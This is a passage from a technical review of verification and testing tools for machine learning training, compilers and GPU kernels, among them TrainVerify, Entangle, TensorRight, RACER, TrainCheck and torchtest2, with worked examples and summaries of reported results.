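TrainVerify checks nnScaler's internal graph, not the program that nnScaler generates from it, so a mistake in generating the program could produce faulty code from a verified plan. The graph also leaves out the code that measures the overall size of the gradient, so Lu and colleagues added an equivalent version by hand. The proof covers their version and could miss an error in the original.

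A mistake in the single-device model, such as OpenAI's reversed reward, would also pass, because both plans would contain it. Since nnScaler produces both plans, an error in how it traces the model could affect them in the same way.

The trusted base also includes the GPU kernels, the library that carries messages between GPUs, and the hardware. For instance, TrainVerify assumes that an all-reduce adds the numbers correctly. It also relies on hand-written definitions of the operations and treats the weight update as a simple local step. Rounding is out of scope, but exact arithmetic makes a missing all-reduce visible as a missing term in the algebra, when it can look like ordinary rounding error in a numerical comparison.

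The biggest obstacle for most teams is probably that TrainVerify needs a framework that exposes a graph with lineage. nnScaler does this with some changes, but Megatron-LM doesn't, because programmers wrote its parallelism by hand in ordinary code. Lu and colleagues suggest that engineers could trace such code and add the lineage afterwards, partly by hand, or connect TrainVerify to Google's XLA compiler. They did neither, so their evidence about Megatron-LM's bugs comes from copies of those bugs in nnScaler.

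### Entangle

Entangle, a tool from New York University and ByteDance, can check some of the code that TrainVerify can't. In *It Takes Two to Entangle*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) applied it to models in Megatron-LM, the serving engine vLLM, Amazon's software for its own chips, and ByteDance's internal framework.

Entangle also uses a single-device model as its specification, but it proves a different property, **refinement**, which means that one can reconstruct the single-device model's outputs from the distributed model's outputs. The reconstruction may only rearrange numbers (for example, by slicing and joining tensors) or combine pieces from different devices (for example, by adding them). If it needs any other arithmetic, such as a division, Entangle reports a bug.

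The user has to say only how the inputs correspond. Entangle works out the rest by going through the single-device model one operation at a time and rewriting each result until it finds a match among the distributed tensors. For example, if the distributed model splits matrix A into left and right halves A₁ and A₂, and B into upper and lower halves B₁ and B₂, a rule of algebra gives

AB = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂

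If one GPU computes C₁ = A₁B₁ and another computes C₂ = A₂B₂, Entangle derives AB = C₁ + C₂ and moves on to the next operation. If it finds no match for an operation, it reports that operation so the programmer knows where to start looking. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* groups Entangle with Scalify and Aerify, which also compare graphs by rewriting them.

Wang and colleagues tested Entangle on nine real bugs, five from ByteDance and four from open-source projects. Eight were already known, and Entangle found the ninth in a mixture-of-experts model whose developer had changed how the GPUs shared the work. After the change, each GPU processed half of the tokens and needed all of the experts' weights, but because of an old setting it still received only half of the weights. If X₁ and X₂ are the two halves of the tokens and A₁ and A₂ the two halves of the weights, the GPUs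 computed X₁A₁ and X₂A₂, but not X₁A₂ or X₂A₁. The final output still had the right size, so a shape check would have passed and the model could have been trained.

*Verify Distributed Deep Learning Model Implementation Refinement with Iterative Relation Inference* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes another ByteDance bug that closely resembles nnScaler's wrong positions, although the two frameworks are unrelated. A developer had given each GPU the right part of the position table in the forward pass, but forgot to do so in a hand-written backward pass.

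The nine bugs also include Hugging Face's gradient accumulation error, but Wang and colleagues appear to have tested a simpler one. They used a small regression model and described the fault as a missing division by the number of accumulation steps. The actual error doesn't affect models with one target per example, so their test doesn't show that Entangle would have caught it.

Refinement can also be too weak to catch a bug. In the four-GPU example, a missing all-reduce leaves 3 and 5 on the two GPUs instead of their sum, 8. Refinement still holds because it allows the correct value to be reconstructed by addition, even though both GPUs have the wrong number. Entangle catches the bug if a later operation squares the value, because 3² + 5² is not 8². If the value is a final gradient, no later operation exposes the bug. Wang and colleagues solved this by letting users state which reconstruction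 they expect, such as identical copies. Three of the nine bugs required such a statement, and two of those were missing all-reduces in optimizers. TrainVerify doesn't need these statements because the lineage already records whether the pieces should be copies or partial results.

Entangle can also raise false alarms, because it may miss a reconstruction that exists, but Wang and colleagues encountered none. It relies on rewrite rules that people wrote from mathematical definitions and PyTorch's documentation, and an incorrect rule could make it accept a faulty model. Each model in the tests needed between 2 and 17 new rules, all shorter than 40 lines.

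Entangle took between 10 and 245 seconds to check a model, while TrainVerify takes hours, but Wang and colleagues tested Entangle on at most eight layers and eight-way parallelism. They argue that one layer is enough when all layers contain the same operations, and that two-way parallelism reveals most bugs. TrainVerify checks the full plan because modern plans may divide each layer differently. Entangle's tests also covered mostly forward passes, and didn't include data or pipeline parallelism because PyTorch's tool for recording graphs couldn't capture them properly. Wang and colleagues attribute both gaps to the recording tools, not to their method.

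Entangle also assumes that the single-device and distributed models include the same optimisations. If an engineer replaces several operations with one faster kernel, the replacement has to appear in both graphs. Entangle can then check how the GPUs divide the work around that kernel, but it can't check whether the kernel computes the same thing as the operations it replaced.

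## Compilers and GPU kernels: proving that optimised code computes the same thing

Engineers write some of the fast kernels that Entangle assumes are correct, and compilers generate others. In both cases, the slower operations that a kernel replaces can serve as its specification.

### What a machine learning compiler does

PyTorch normally runs a model one operation at a time. To compute max(2x + 1, 0) for a large tensor x, the GPU reads x from memory, doubles it, writes the result to memory, reads that result back to add 1, and so on. A compiler can merge these steps into one kernel that reads x once and writes the answer once. It can also replace operations with faster ones, delete operations whose results are unused, and reuse memory.

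Users turn on PyTorch's compiler with `torch.compile`. Its TorchDynamo component reads the Python program as it runs and records the tensor operations as a graph. TorchInductor then optimises the graph and writes low-level code, usually in C++ for CPUs and in the kernel language Triton for GPUs. Other compilers turn this code into machine instructions. XLA, the Google compiler involved in Anthropic's top-k fault, also works on graphs.

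The compiled program should return the same results as the original, apart from rounding. Nobody has to write this specification, because everyone who compiles a model already has the original program.

### A rewrite rule and its side condition

Much of a compiler's optimisation consists of rewrite rules, which replace one pattern in the graph with a cheaper equivalent. Arora, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TensorRight*, use a rule about padding as an example. Let pad(Y, l) add l zeros to the start of a list Y. Two paddings in a row can then become one:

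pad(pad(Y, l₁), l₂) → pad(Y, l₁ + l₂)

This rewrite can fail because XLA also allows negative padding, which removes numbers from the start. Suppose Y = [5, 7], l₁ = −1 and l₂ = 1. The original program removes the 5 and then adds a zero in its place, which gives [0, 7]. The rewritten program pads by −1 + 1 = 0 and returns [5, 7], which has the same length, so the error doesn't cause a crash.

Arora and colleagues therefore require l₁ ≥ 0 and l₂ ≥ 0. This is stricter than necessary, since the rule fails only when l₁ is negative and l₂ is positive. A compiler with this condition would miss some safe merges but never give a wrong answer.

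A rule can also be right for lists and wrong for matrices. Suppose one program keeps the first half of a tensor along every dimension (rounding up), and another keeps every second element along every dimension, starting with the first. Both then set to zero every entry whose index is at least 1 in every dimension, counting from 0. For the list [1, 2, 3], the programs keep [1, 2] and [1, 3], and both end with [1, 0]. No test on a list would reveal a difference, but for the matrix with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), the first program returns the rows (1, 2) and (4, 0), and the second returns (1, 3) and (7, 0).

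### TensorRight's proofs for tensors of any size

TensorRight proves rewrite rules correct for tensors with any number of dimensions, each of any length. The lengths are easier to handle, because a solver can treat them as unknown whole numbers and the tensor as an unknown function from positions to values. But the solver needs a fixed number of dimensions, so Arora and colleagues had to prove that if a rule holds for a few particular numbers of dimensions, it holds for any number.

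The padding rule shows how this works. Suppose it failed for some tensor with ten dimensions, so that the two sides differed at some position. What they return there depends on whether the position is at least l₂ in every dimension and whether it is at least l₁ + l₂ in every dimension. If either condition is false, a single dimension is enough to show it. We can keep one such dimension for each condition and discard the other eight, and the two sides will still differ. Any failure in ten dimensions therefore implies a failure in two, so it is enough to check tensors with one and two dimensions.

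Some rules read the same tensor at several positions. Discarding dimensions could then make two different positions coincide, so the argument also keeps one dimension for each pair of positions. With m questions and n positions, it is enough to check up to

m + n(n − 1)/2

dimensions, or one if this comes to zero. Some rules treat different groups of dimensions differently, and TensorRight calculates a limit for each group.

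Arora and colleagues tried TensorRight on all 175 rules in XLA's algebraic simplifier, the part of the compiler that applies rules like these. They could express 121 of the rules and prove 115, 108 of them in under a second each. An earlier system, PET, could express 18 and prove 16, and only for tensors of fixed size.

More than half of the 54 rules that TensorRight couldn't state involve operations such as reshape, which can turn a 2 × 6 matrix into a 3 × 4 one. Reshape depends on the order in which a tensor's numbers are laid out, so the argument about discarding dimensions fails. Another 19 rules apply arithmetic to each element separately. The obstacles there included floating-point precision and the solvers' lack of support for logarithms and powers. Most of the rest use operations that Arora and colleagues hadn't implemented, such as scatter and gather, which write and read at positions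 listed in another tensor. Of the six rules they could state but not prove, the solver ran out of time on three, and the other three needed facts about sums that TensorRight lacked.

Some of the proofs needed human help. For 17 rules that involve sums, a person had to supply a hint about which terms on the two sides correspond, and for four of these the person also had to finish the proof.

Arora and colleagues report no incorrect rules in XLA, but they found some that were more cautious than necessary. One merges padding into a convolution, but only if there are no gaps between the elements. XLA's developers wrote of the general case, in a code comment, that "we cowardly refuse to think about it". TensorRight proved the correctness of a version that handles the gaps. If the convolution spaces its inputs two apart, for instance, one zero of padding before the spacing becomes two positions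 of padding after it. Such proofs can make a compiler faster as well as safer, because developers no longer have to avoid cases they find hard to reason about.

TensorRight's proofs cover XLA's rules as people rewrote them in TensorRight's own language. XLA itself applies the rules in C++, and the proofs wouldn't catch a mistake in that code, such as a forgotten side condition.

### Silent bugs in the PyTorch compiler

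Rewrite rules are only part of a compiler, and most bugs may be elsewhere. Li and colleagues found that wrong compiler outputs were almost as common as compiler crashes among PyTorch's high-priority issues. They also studied individual bugs, starting with 2,542 closed GitHub issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that mentioned `torch.compile`. After removing feature requests, crashes, duplicates and reports without a clear cause, they had 116 confirmed bugs that silently made a compiled model return wrong results. One compiler bug of this kind stopped OLMo, an industrial language model, from converging in training.

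| Where the bug arose | Bugs | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the graph | 18 | Custom code recorded incompletely, needed operations deleted, unsupported functions dropped |
| Reusing a saved graph | 5 | An incomplete check that the graph still applies |
| Breaking operations into simpler ones | 21 | Wrong results for some parameters or edge cases |
| Generating low-level code | 23 | Numerical instability, missing edge cases |
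| Updating tensors in place | 25 | Lost track of which tensors share memory |
| Arranging tensors in memory | 14 | Operations that expect different memory layouts |
| Other | 10 | Compiler settings, precision, bugs in Triton |

Proofs of the rewrite rules would most clearly remove 13 of the 21 bugs in which the compiler broke an operation into simpler ones. In those 13, the simpler operations didn't compute the same thing as the original. One involved `diag_embed`, which places numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. PyTorch lets users specify a dimension with a negative number, which counts from the end. When they did, the compiler's replacement put a new dimension in the wrong place. An attempt to prove the replacement correct for every allowed parameter would have failed on the negative ones.

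A generous count would add 19 bugs that Li and colleagues attribute to faulty optimisations: another 6 of those 21, 5 from recording the graph and 8 from updating tensors in place. That would bring the total to 32 of the 116 bugs, or 28%. But catching some of these would require a broader specification than equality of tensors. In one, the compiler deleted a call that set the random seed, because the call didn't seem to contribute to the result.

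Proving the rewrite rules correct would leave most of the other 84 bugs in place, often because the graph is already wrong before any rule is applied. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the next number from the list 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 each time it runs. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 because it kept using an old graph after the model's counter had changed, which could happen even if every rewrite of that graph was correct.

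Tensors that share memory cause a different problem. TensorRight treats a tensor as a table of values, so changing one tensor can't affect another. In PyTorch, two names can refer to overlapping memory, so an update through one must also be visible through the other. In 17 of the 25 bugs with in-place updates, the compiler failed to track this overlap. A proof would need a model of memory to catch these bugs. Another 13 bugs, in low-level code, were numerical, caused by an unstable formula or the wrong precision. A proof over the real numbers would miss many of them.

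### What automatic testing found in the compiler

Fuzzers generate large numbers of test programs automatically. Those that Li and colleagues examined run each program with and without the compiler and compare the results. From their 116 bugs, they chose 77 that they could reproduce on ordinary hardware, and ran five existing fuzzers on the affected versions of PyTorch. Together the fuzzers found 26 of the 77. The best two, NeuRI and WhiteFox, found 12 each.

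The fuzzers did best on bugs in individual operations, finding 17 of 33, and found 6 of the 22 memory bugs. They missed all 15 bugs in recording or reusing graphs. Four of those 15 need a special test, such as running the same compiled model several times, whereas the fuzzers run it once. Most of the others involve parts of PyTorch that the fuzzers never put in their programs. When the fuzzers missed a bug in an individual operation, they had often tried the right operation but not the extreme value or unusual parameter that triggers the bug.

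Li and colleagues then built a tool, AlignGuard. A language model reads an old bug report and its fix, identifies what triggered the bug, and writes rules for changing other tests to create similar conditions. Another model applies these rules to 341 of PyTorch's existing compiler tests. AlignGuard found 23 new silent bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them, marked 14 as high priority, and have fixed 10.

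Twelve of the new bugs concern memory. In one test, the program doubles x from (0, 1) to (0, 2), copies it into a larger tensor c, swaps the first two numbers of c and adds x to them. The answer should be (2, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 2). The compiled program returned (4, 0), which is the result if the swap also changes x.

Li and colleagues didn't run AlignGuard on the 77 old bugs. That would have been a poor test, because they had used those bugs to design it. So nobody knows what share of compiler bugs it would catch. AlignGuard still uses the simplest specification, that the compiled model must agree with the uncompiled one, and finds new bugs mainly by choosing better inputs.

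### Proving that two GPU kernels agree

The checkers Volta and RACER examine compiled kernels by reading PTX, the lowest-level instruction set that NVIDIA documents publicly. CUDA and Triton kernels both compile to PTX, so it doesn't matter who or what wrote them. The checkers run each kernel on symbols instead of numbers. This produces a formula for each output cell, and the checkers then compare the kernels' formulas.

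Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, describe Volta and use softmax as an example. Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. For two scores, the textbook formula for the first probability is

eˣ⁰ / (eˣ⁰ + eˣ¹)

where x0 and x1 are the scores. The fast attention kernel FlashAttention subtracts the larger score M from both:

eˣ⁰⁻ᴹ / (eˣ⁰⁻ᴹ + eˣ¹⁻ᴹ)

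Multiplying the top and bottom by eᴹ turns this into the textbook formula. Volta does this kind of algebra automatically. For expressions built from polynomials and their exponentials, Driscoll and colleagues proved that collecting like terms is always enough to determine whether two formulas are equal.

Both tools treat numbers as exact, as TrainVerify does. This prevents false alarms when a fast kernel adds numbers in a different order from its reference. But it also lets the textbook softmax pass even though it overflows in 32-bit arithmetic when a score is 100, much like the unstable softplus formula.

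The other difficulty is concurrency. A kernel runs as many threads at once, grouped into blocks whose threads share some memory. In the textbook softmax kernel, each thread computes one exponential, writes it to shared memory, and then adds up all the exponentials in the block. If a thread starts adding before the others have finished writing, it gets the wrong sum. To prevent this, the programmer adds a barrier, a point that no thread in the block may pass until all of them have reached it. Without the barrier there is a data race, and the result depends on timing. A test can then pass repeatedly and miss the bug, because the threads may happen to finish writing before any of them starts adding.

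Volta runs the threads in one fixed order, since there are too many possible orders to try them all, and records which memory locations each thread reads and writes between barriers. If two threads access the same location without a barrier between the two accesses, and at least one writes to it, Volta reports a race. Driscoll and colleagues proved that if there is no race or deadlock, every order gives the same result, and checked the central step of the proof in the proof assistant Agda.

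A well-known NVIDIA tutorial presents seven increasingly fast kernels for adding up a list of numbers. Volta proved that the second, third and fourth compute the same thing as the first, and rejected the last three because of data races. Those three rely on threads in a group of 32 staying in step. Older NVIDIA software guaranteed this but newer versions don't, so the kernels could have passed every test when the author wrote them.

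Volta works only if the size of every tensor and the path each thread takes through the code are known. This excludes top-k kernels, because their path depends on which numbers are larger. Volta also compares only one block from each kernel and assumes the other blocks behave the same way.

### RACER's search through 2,408 kernels

Vu and Tan (2026) removed several of these restrictions in *RACER* and looked for bugs in code that people use. RACER runs all the blocks, so the two kernels may divide the work between blocks differently. It can also handle computations that need several kernels in a row. It accepts kernels in which many threads use atomic operations to add to the same memory cell. These operations prevent updates from being lost but don't fix their order, which RACER allows because the order of additions doesn't change a sum in exact arithmetic. RACER does not check a kernel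 if it can't model something the kernel does.

Vu and Tan's example is a bug from the serving engine vLLM. Rotary embeddings rotate pairs of numbers. Models related to GPT-J pair neighbouring numbers, but vLLM used a kernel that pairs a number from the first half of the list with one from the second half. For a list of four numbers x₀ to x₃, the first output should be cx₀ − sx₁, where c and s define the rotation, but the kernel computed cx₀ − sx₂. RACER subtracts the correct formula from the kernel's to get s(x₁ − x₂), then looks for values that make the difference nonzero. One such counterexample is s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, which a developer can check by hand.

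Vu and Tan collected 2,408 kernels, mostly from open-source libraries. RACER proved 1,698 of them (70.5%) equivalent to a reference in at least one configuration and found no possible bugs in any other configuration. It could not analyse 499 (20.7%), for instance because memory addresses depended on the data. It reported a possible bug in another 197 and timed out on the remaining 14.

After examining the suspicious cases, Vu and Tan counted 82 separate bugs in 23 libraries. Six of the bugs were already known. Maintainers or independent contributors have confirmed 41 of the 76 new ones, and 29 of those 41 are fixed. RACER found 76 of the 82 bugs automatically, and Vu and Tan found the other six by reading kernels for which it had returned no verdict.

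They also asked how many of these bugs ordinary comparison with a reference could have found. They imagined a tester with unlimited computing power who tries every possible tensor input in a configuration that triggers the bug:

| Why tests overlook the bug | Bugs | Found by the ideal tester |
|---|---|---|
| Only rare input values trigger it | 7 | 7 |
| It depends on old memory contents or on settings that tests don't vary | 11 | 0 |
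| The kernel writes outside its output | 6 | 0 |
| The error is smaller than the test's tolerance | 6 | 0 |
| Other reasons, including untested code and data races | 52 | 40 |
| Total | 82 | 47 |

One kernel should set every number from −0.5 to 0.5 to zero, including the endpoints, but it leaves exactly 0.5 unchanged. Random tests almost never produce that number. Another kernel adds its results to an uninitialised memory cell. If the cell already holds c, the answer is too large by c, but in tests the cell often happens to contain zero. A third kernel should write 64 numbers but writes 4,096. The 64 numbers are correct, so the test passes even though the kernel overwrites other data.

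The strongest reason to use exact algebra is that it can catch bugs whose errors are smaller than a test's tolerance. A kernel in the library FlagGems stores r = 1/√(v + ε), where v is a variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To recover v it should compute 1/r² − ε, but it computes 1/r² + ε, so the result is too high by 2ε. If v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, it gets 1.00002. A test that allows for rounding has to accept an error this small, but comparing the formulas algebraically reveals the extra 2ε.

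Vu and Tan warn that such errors can build up over millions of steps and ruin a training run. This error probably wouldn't, because the kernel uses the result to update a running average. If each value is 2ε too high, the average is at most 2ε too high. Some bugs that only algebra can find may therefore matter little.

The comparison also favours RACER, because Vu and Tan found all 82 bugs with it. Volta detected 9 of them and NVIDIA's memory checker, compute-sanitizer, detected 18, but nobody has counted the bugs that those tools would find and RACER would miss. RACER's proofs hold only for the tensor sizes and launch settings that Vu and Tan tried, whereas TensorRight's cover every size. Some of the references were also weak. When no independent implementation was available, Vu and Tan sometimes had an AI agent write a simple one, or compared a kernel with itself under different settings.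 Comparing a kernel with itself would miss any mistake that doesn't depend on the settings.

*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) describes Dirigo, a checker that compares CUDA kernels directly with PyTorch code. Unlike Volta, Dirigo doesn't require anyone to write a reference kernel, and the PyTorch version is usually short enough for a person to read.

### Why agreement between two implementations is a weak specification

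Most tests of machine learning libraries rely on differential testing, which runs two implementations on the same input and reports a bug if the results differ too much. A popular version compares a function's results on a CPU and a GPU. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, which describes a tool called TransFuzz, shows how many bugs this can miss.

TransFuzz starts with 7,466 old PyTorch issues. For each one, a language model identifies the faulty function, the conditions that triggered the bug, and how a program could detect it. TransFuzz then looks for functions with a similar purpose, and the model writes a test for each, with a new criterion for what counts as wrong. AlignGuard also learns from old bugs, but uses the same criterion for every test.

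CPU–GPU comparison would have missed 30 of TransFuzz's 31 silent PyTorch bugs, but many of the bugs have nothing to do with numerical results. Seven were misleading messages, one made a function slow, and 14 were functions that didn't behave as intended, such as random seeds that had no proper effect in compiled code. Only four were wrong outputs, and two of those came from functions that report whether the hardware or system supports a feature. One was a wrong gradient, in a function called hardswish. The result therefore shows that CPU–GPU comparison can catch few kinds of silent bug, but it is little evidence of how many numerical errors the comparison misses.

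Writing a separate criterion for every test is risky because the criterion can be wrong. In one old bug, compiled PyTorch gave different answers for a × b and b × a. The language model transferred this to `fmod`, which computes the remainder after division, and wrote a test that required the same symmetry. But 7 divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, while 3 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, so the error was in the specification, not the function. TransFuzz's validation step, in which a language model looks for such mistakes, rejected this test.

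Requiring two versions of a function to agree is a weak specification, mainly because it doesn't define the right answer. If f and g are the CPU and GPU versions, f(x) = g(x) also holds when both return the same wrong answer. This happens often, since the two versions may come from the same formula and share the code that processes the function's arguments. Disagreement doesn't prove there is a bug either, because the versions can differ through rounding or draw different random numbers.

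A proof of equivalence is much stronger than a differential test, since it covers every input in its scope and needs no tolerance. But like a differential test, it can't detect an error that both programs share. For example, OpenAI's paper on human preferences printed its loss formula without the minus sign. If two teams copied that formula, a checker could prove that their programs agree for every input, even though both would be wrong.

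## TrainCheck and torchtest2: checking rules before and during training

TrainVerify, Entangle and RACER all compare one program with another. Another approach is to watch a single training run and raise an alarm when it breaks a rule that every correct run obeys. BLOOM-176B is the usual example of why this is worth doing. Hugging Face trained this language model, which has 176 billion weights, in 2022, using 384 GPUs for three and a half months.

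### The copies that drifted apart

BLOOM's training used tensor parallelism. The GPUs kept whole copies of the normalisation layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights. These copies should have stayed equal, but a bug in DeepSpeed's gradient clipping made them diverge.

Clipping prevents very large updates by scaling down the whole gradient when its overall size exceeds a limit. If the size is 4 and the limit is 1, the optimizer should divide every number in the gradient by 4. In the faulty code, only the first GPU in each group clipped the gradients of the copied layers. If a copied weight had a gradient of 0.8, the first GPU would use 0.2 and the others would use 0.8. If each update is the gradient times a learning rate of 0.1, the copies would differ by 0.06 after one step.

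The mistake was in a function that collects gradients for two purposes. The function has to leave out duplicates when measuring the overall size of the gradient, so that it doesn't count the same numbers several times, but it has to include all the gradients when clipping them. The code that left out duplicates was in the clipping branch.

Nothing crashed, and the loss and accuracy looked normal because each GPU could keep training with its own copies. The damage would have appeared only when someone merged the pieces into one model, but the developers happened to find it earlier while investigating something else. Jiang and colleagues said in a conference talk that noticing the problem took 10 days and diagnosing and fixing it took 4 more, though their paper gives 12 days for the diagnosis and fix. Merging the weights and limiting the damage took another 9 days. When they reproduced the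 bug in a small language model, merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000.

### How TrainCheck infers a rule

TrainCheck, the tool that Jiang and colleagues built, infers rules like this one from programs that are presumably correct, such as official tutorials.

TrainCheck first records what happens when these programs run. It wraps the library's functions to record each call's arguments and results, and it also records changes to the model and the optimizer. Each record includes context, such as the training step and the GPU's position in its group. Whole tensors would take up too much space, so TrainCheck stores a hash of each one, a short number computed from the tensor's contents that is the same for equal tensors.

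TrainCheck then proposes rules by filling in five templates:

- Two values must be equal.
- One event must happen during another. For example, a call to the optimizer must change the weights.
- Certain calls must happen in a certain order, such as clearing the old gradients before computing new ones.
- An argument must be the same, or different, in every call to a function.
- A function's output must have a certain property, such as the same batch size as its input.

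Most proposals hold only some of the time, so TrainCheck looks for conditions that separate the cases where a rule holds from those where it fails. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with three records from a model trained with tensor parallelism:

| Record | Weights | Position of GPU | Sliced across GPUs? | Stored on a GPU? | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `layernorm.weight` | 0 | No | Yes | 411977 |
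| 2 | `layernorm.weight` | 1 | No | Yes | 411977 |
| 3 | `dense_h_to_4h.bias` | 1 | Yes | Yes | 650462 |

The proposed rule is that any two sets of weights are equal. It holds for records 1 and 2 and fails for the other two pairs. Records 1 and 2 have the same name, come from different GPUs and contain weights that aren't sliced. Each of the failing pairs lacks at least one of these features, so TrainCheck keeps all three as conditions. All the weights are stored on a GPU, but that is also true of the failing pairs, so TrainCheck drops this condition. In full, the inferred invariant is:

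Consistent(`torch.nn.Parameter.data`, `torch.nn.Parameter.data`)
if UNEQUAL(`TP_RANK`) and EQUAL(`step`) and EQUAL(`name`) and CONSTANT(`tensor_model_parallel`, false)

In words, two copies of a set of weights must be equal if they have the same name, come from the same training step, are on different GPUs in a tensor-parallel group, and aren't sliced.

Earlier tools that infer invariants for ordinary software usually keep or discard a rule based on how often it holds. That approach would have discarded this rule, because without its conditions it failed 38 times for each time it held. It can also keep useless rules. In the recorded runs, whether a tensor was on a GPU nearly always matched whether it needed a gradient, though the two are unrelated. TrainCheck rejected that rule because it found no conditions that explained the exceptions.

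The example runs can be small. Jiang and colleagues inferred the BLOOM rule from a two-GPU run with a different DeepSpeed optimizer that didn't have the bug. When they reproduced the BLOOM fault, clipping first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck raised an alarm in the third. TrainCheck compares hashes, so it can detect a difference of 0.00000001 in one number.

### TrainCheck's results

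Jiang and colleagues first collected 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from GitHub. Users' own code caused 32% of them and frameworks another 32%. Mathematical operations and hardware caused 12% each, compilers caused 8%, and other causes accounted for the rest. For the main test, they reproduced 20 errors, 6 from this collection and 14 new ones.

TrainCheck detected 18 of the 20 faults, all within one training step of the fault first taking effect. Its alarm identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other 8. Tools that monitor loss, accuracy and gradient size caught only two, both cases where the model had completely stopped learning. Two tools for checking tensor shapes caught one more.

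The two bugs TrainCheck missed both involved values it doesn't record. In one, Hugging Face's Trainer miscalculated the total number of steps when gradient accumulation was on, so it stopped too early. Each step was correct, and TrainCheck doesn't record ordinary Python numbers such as a step count. In the other, a function that saves checkpoints built a corrupted copy of the model in a local variable, which TrainCheck doesn't record either.

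The 18 detections also depended on choosing suitable example programs. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the test for these 18 errors with two randomly chosen programs similar to the faulty one, TrainCheck detected 82% of them on average. With five general tutorials, it detected 76%. One error involved a mixture-of-experts layer in DeepSpeed, and only one of the 15 available DeepSpeed tutorials trains a model with such a layer.

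TrainCheck also helped diagnose six bugs in DeepSpeed and Accelerate, a Hugging Face library for distributed training. Users had already reported the problems, but the causes were unknown. Three of the six bugs end in an error message or a hang, so they aren't silent in the usual sense.

After an alarm, a developer has to read a list of broken rules, which can include false alarms. In the Accelerate case, a user's model had stopped learning when trained on several GPUs. TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, and Jiang and colleagues judged 52 of them to be real signs of the bug. Many of the 52 showed that the optimizer performed no arithmetic on the weights. The user had created the optimizer before wrapping the model for distributed training. Wrapping replaced the model's weights with new ones, but the optimizer still held the old ones. The other 48 alarms were false. For example, 26 were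 raised because the program never called ReLU, a function that the example model used but the user's model didn't need.

False alarms are rarer when the example programs resemble the one being checked. Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 training programs without known bugs, divided into four groups by task. The false alarm rate was below 2% when the rules were inferred from five or six programs in the same group, and below 5% when they were inferred from two or three. If these are percentages of the rules checked, a developer who deploys 100 rules inferred from five or six similar programs should expect at most about two false alarms on a program without bugs, which seems tolerable.

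In a test of nine programs, each checked against 100 rules, five ran within 3% of their normal speed. An image classifier took 11% longer per step and a BERT language model 17%. The worst slowdowns, 40% and 63%, were in toy models whose steps are so short that any extra work is noticeable. Jiang and Huang (2026), in *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, recommend TrainCheck for training runs that use thousands of GPUs for weeks, but all nine test programs ran on a single server. TrainCheck also can't analyse code that `torch.compile` has optimised, or the inside of GPU kernels.

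### torchtest2's checks on a single batch

TrainCheck needs a complete training program and correct examples, which may not exist while someone is still writing a new model. torchtest2 needs only the model and one batch of data. It runs 18 checks that Gwardys wrote by hand, then restores the model's original state. The median time is one second.

Several checks are simple rules about learning. Every weight that is supposed to learn must be in the optimizer, receive a gradient and change after one update. Weights the user has frozen must stay the same. For a classifier with C classes, the loss before training should be close to ln C, the loss from giving every class the same probability. With 10 classes that is about 2.3, and a much higher value suggests the untrained model is too confident.

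torchtest2 also checks whether the examples in a batch affect each other. It replaces the first example with a copy of the second and runs the model again, and the outputs for all the other examples must stay the same. This check revealed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. GCViT divides images into windows and gives each window some numbers computed from the whole image. For two images A and B with two windows each, the windows are in the order A, A, B, B, but the code supplied these numbers in the order A, B, A, B. Some windows received information about the wrong image, so the model's predictions depended on which other images were in the batch. The effect was small, with outputs changing by up to 0.01 when their average size was 0.21.

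### Injected bugs and real bugs

Gwardys froze torchtest2's code and tested it on 191 models from families not used in its development. Gwardys injected 15 kinds of bug into these models, producing 2,561 faulty models. A bug counted as detected only if torchtest2 reported a failure on the faulty model and none on the same model without the bug.

| Method | Injected bugs detected |
|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% |
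| A monitor that watches 100 training steps | 48% |
| The original torchtest library from 2019 | 40% |
| Checking that the model can memorise one batch | 22% |

Many faulty models pass the popular test of memorising one batch. For example, a model that mixes up the examples in a batch or ignores half of its input can still memorise a few examples.

torchtest2's rate varied greatly between kinds of bug. It detected 94% of layers that the code never called, but no cases where dropout stayed on after training. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and some people do this deliberately when they use a model, so torchtest2 issues only a warning. If new warnings count as well as failures, the overall rate rises to 90%.

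torchtest2 also reported failures on 11 of the 191 healthy models. Repeating the test with other random numbers brought this to 14. Gwardys found that five were false alarms and one came from shrinking the model for the test. The other eight were true statements about the model, though not always bugs. Three of those models ignored the attention mask, which is supposed to stop them from reading the padding at the end of a short text.

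The 78% is good evidence that the checks work on unfamiliar models. But Gwardys chose both the checks and the injected bugs, and all these bugs were in the model, its optimizer or its loss. Real bugs are often elsewhere. Gwardys examined all 28 PyTorch bugs with runnable code in a collection that other researchers had taken from Stack Overflow:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| The program crashes | 13 |
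| The post is a question, not a bug | 6 |
| Silent bug outside torchtest2's reach | 6 |
| Silent bug within its reach | 3 |

torchtest2 flagged all three bugs within its reach. One program applied log-softmax to a single output. Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so a single score always gets probability 1, and its logarithm is always 0. The model therefore returned 0 for every input.

The six silent bugs that torchtest2 could not catch were in the code around the model. One program shuffled the inputs and the labels separately, so each picture got another picture's label. torchtest2 would find nothing wrong with the model, because the batch of pictures and labels would be in the normal format and the model could even memorise it. Another program never reset its running total of the loss, and a third calculated the accuracy incorrectly. torchtest2 runs neither the user's training loop nor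 the code that measures accuracy, so it could not catch either of these bugs.

The figure of 3 out of 28 understates torchtest2's usefulness, because the 28 include 6 questions and 13 crashes, which are noticeable without it. It could catch three of the nine silent bugs.

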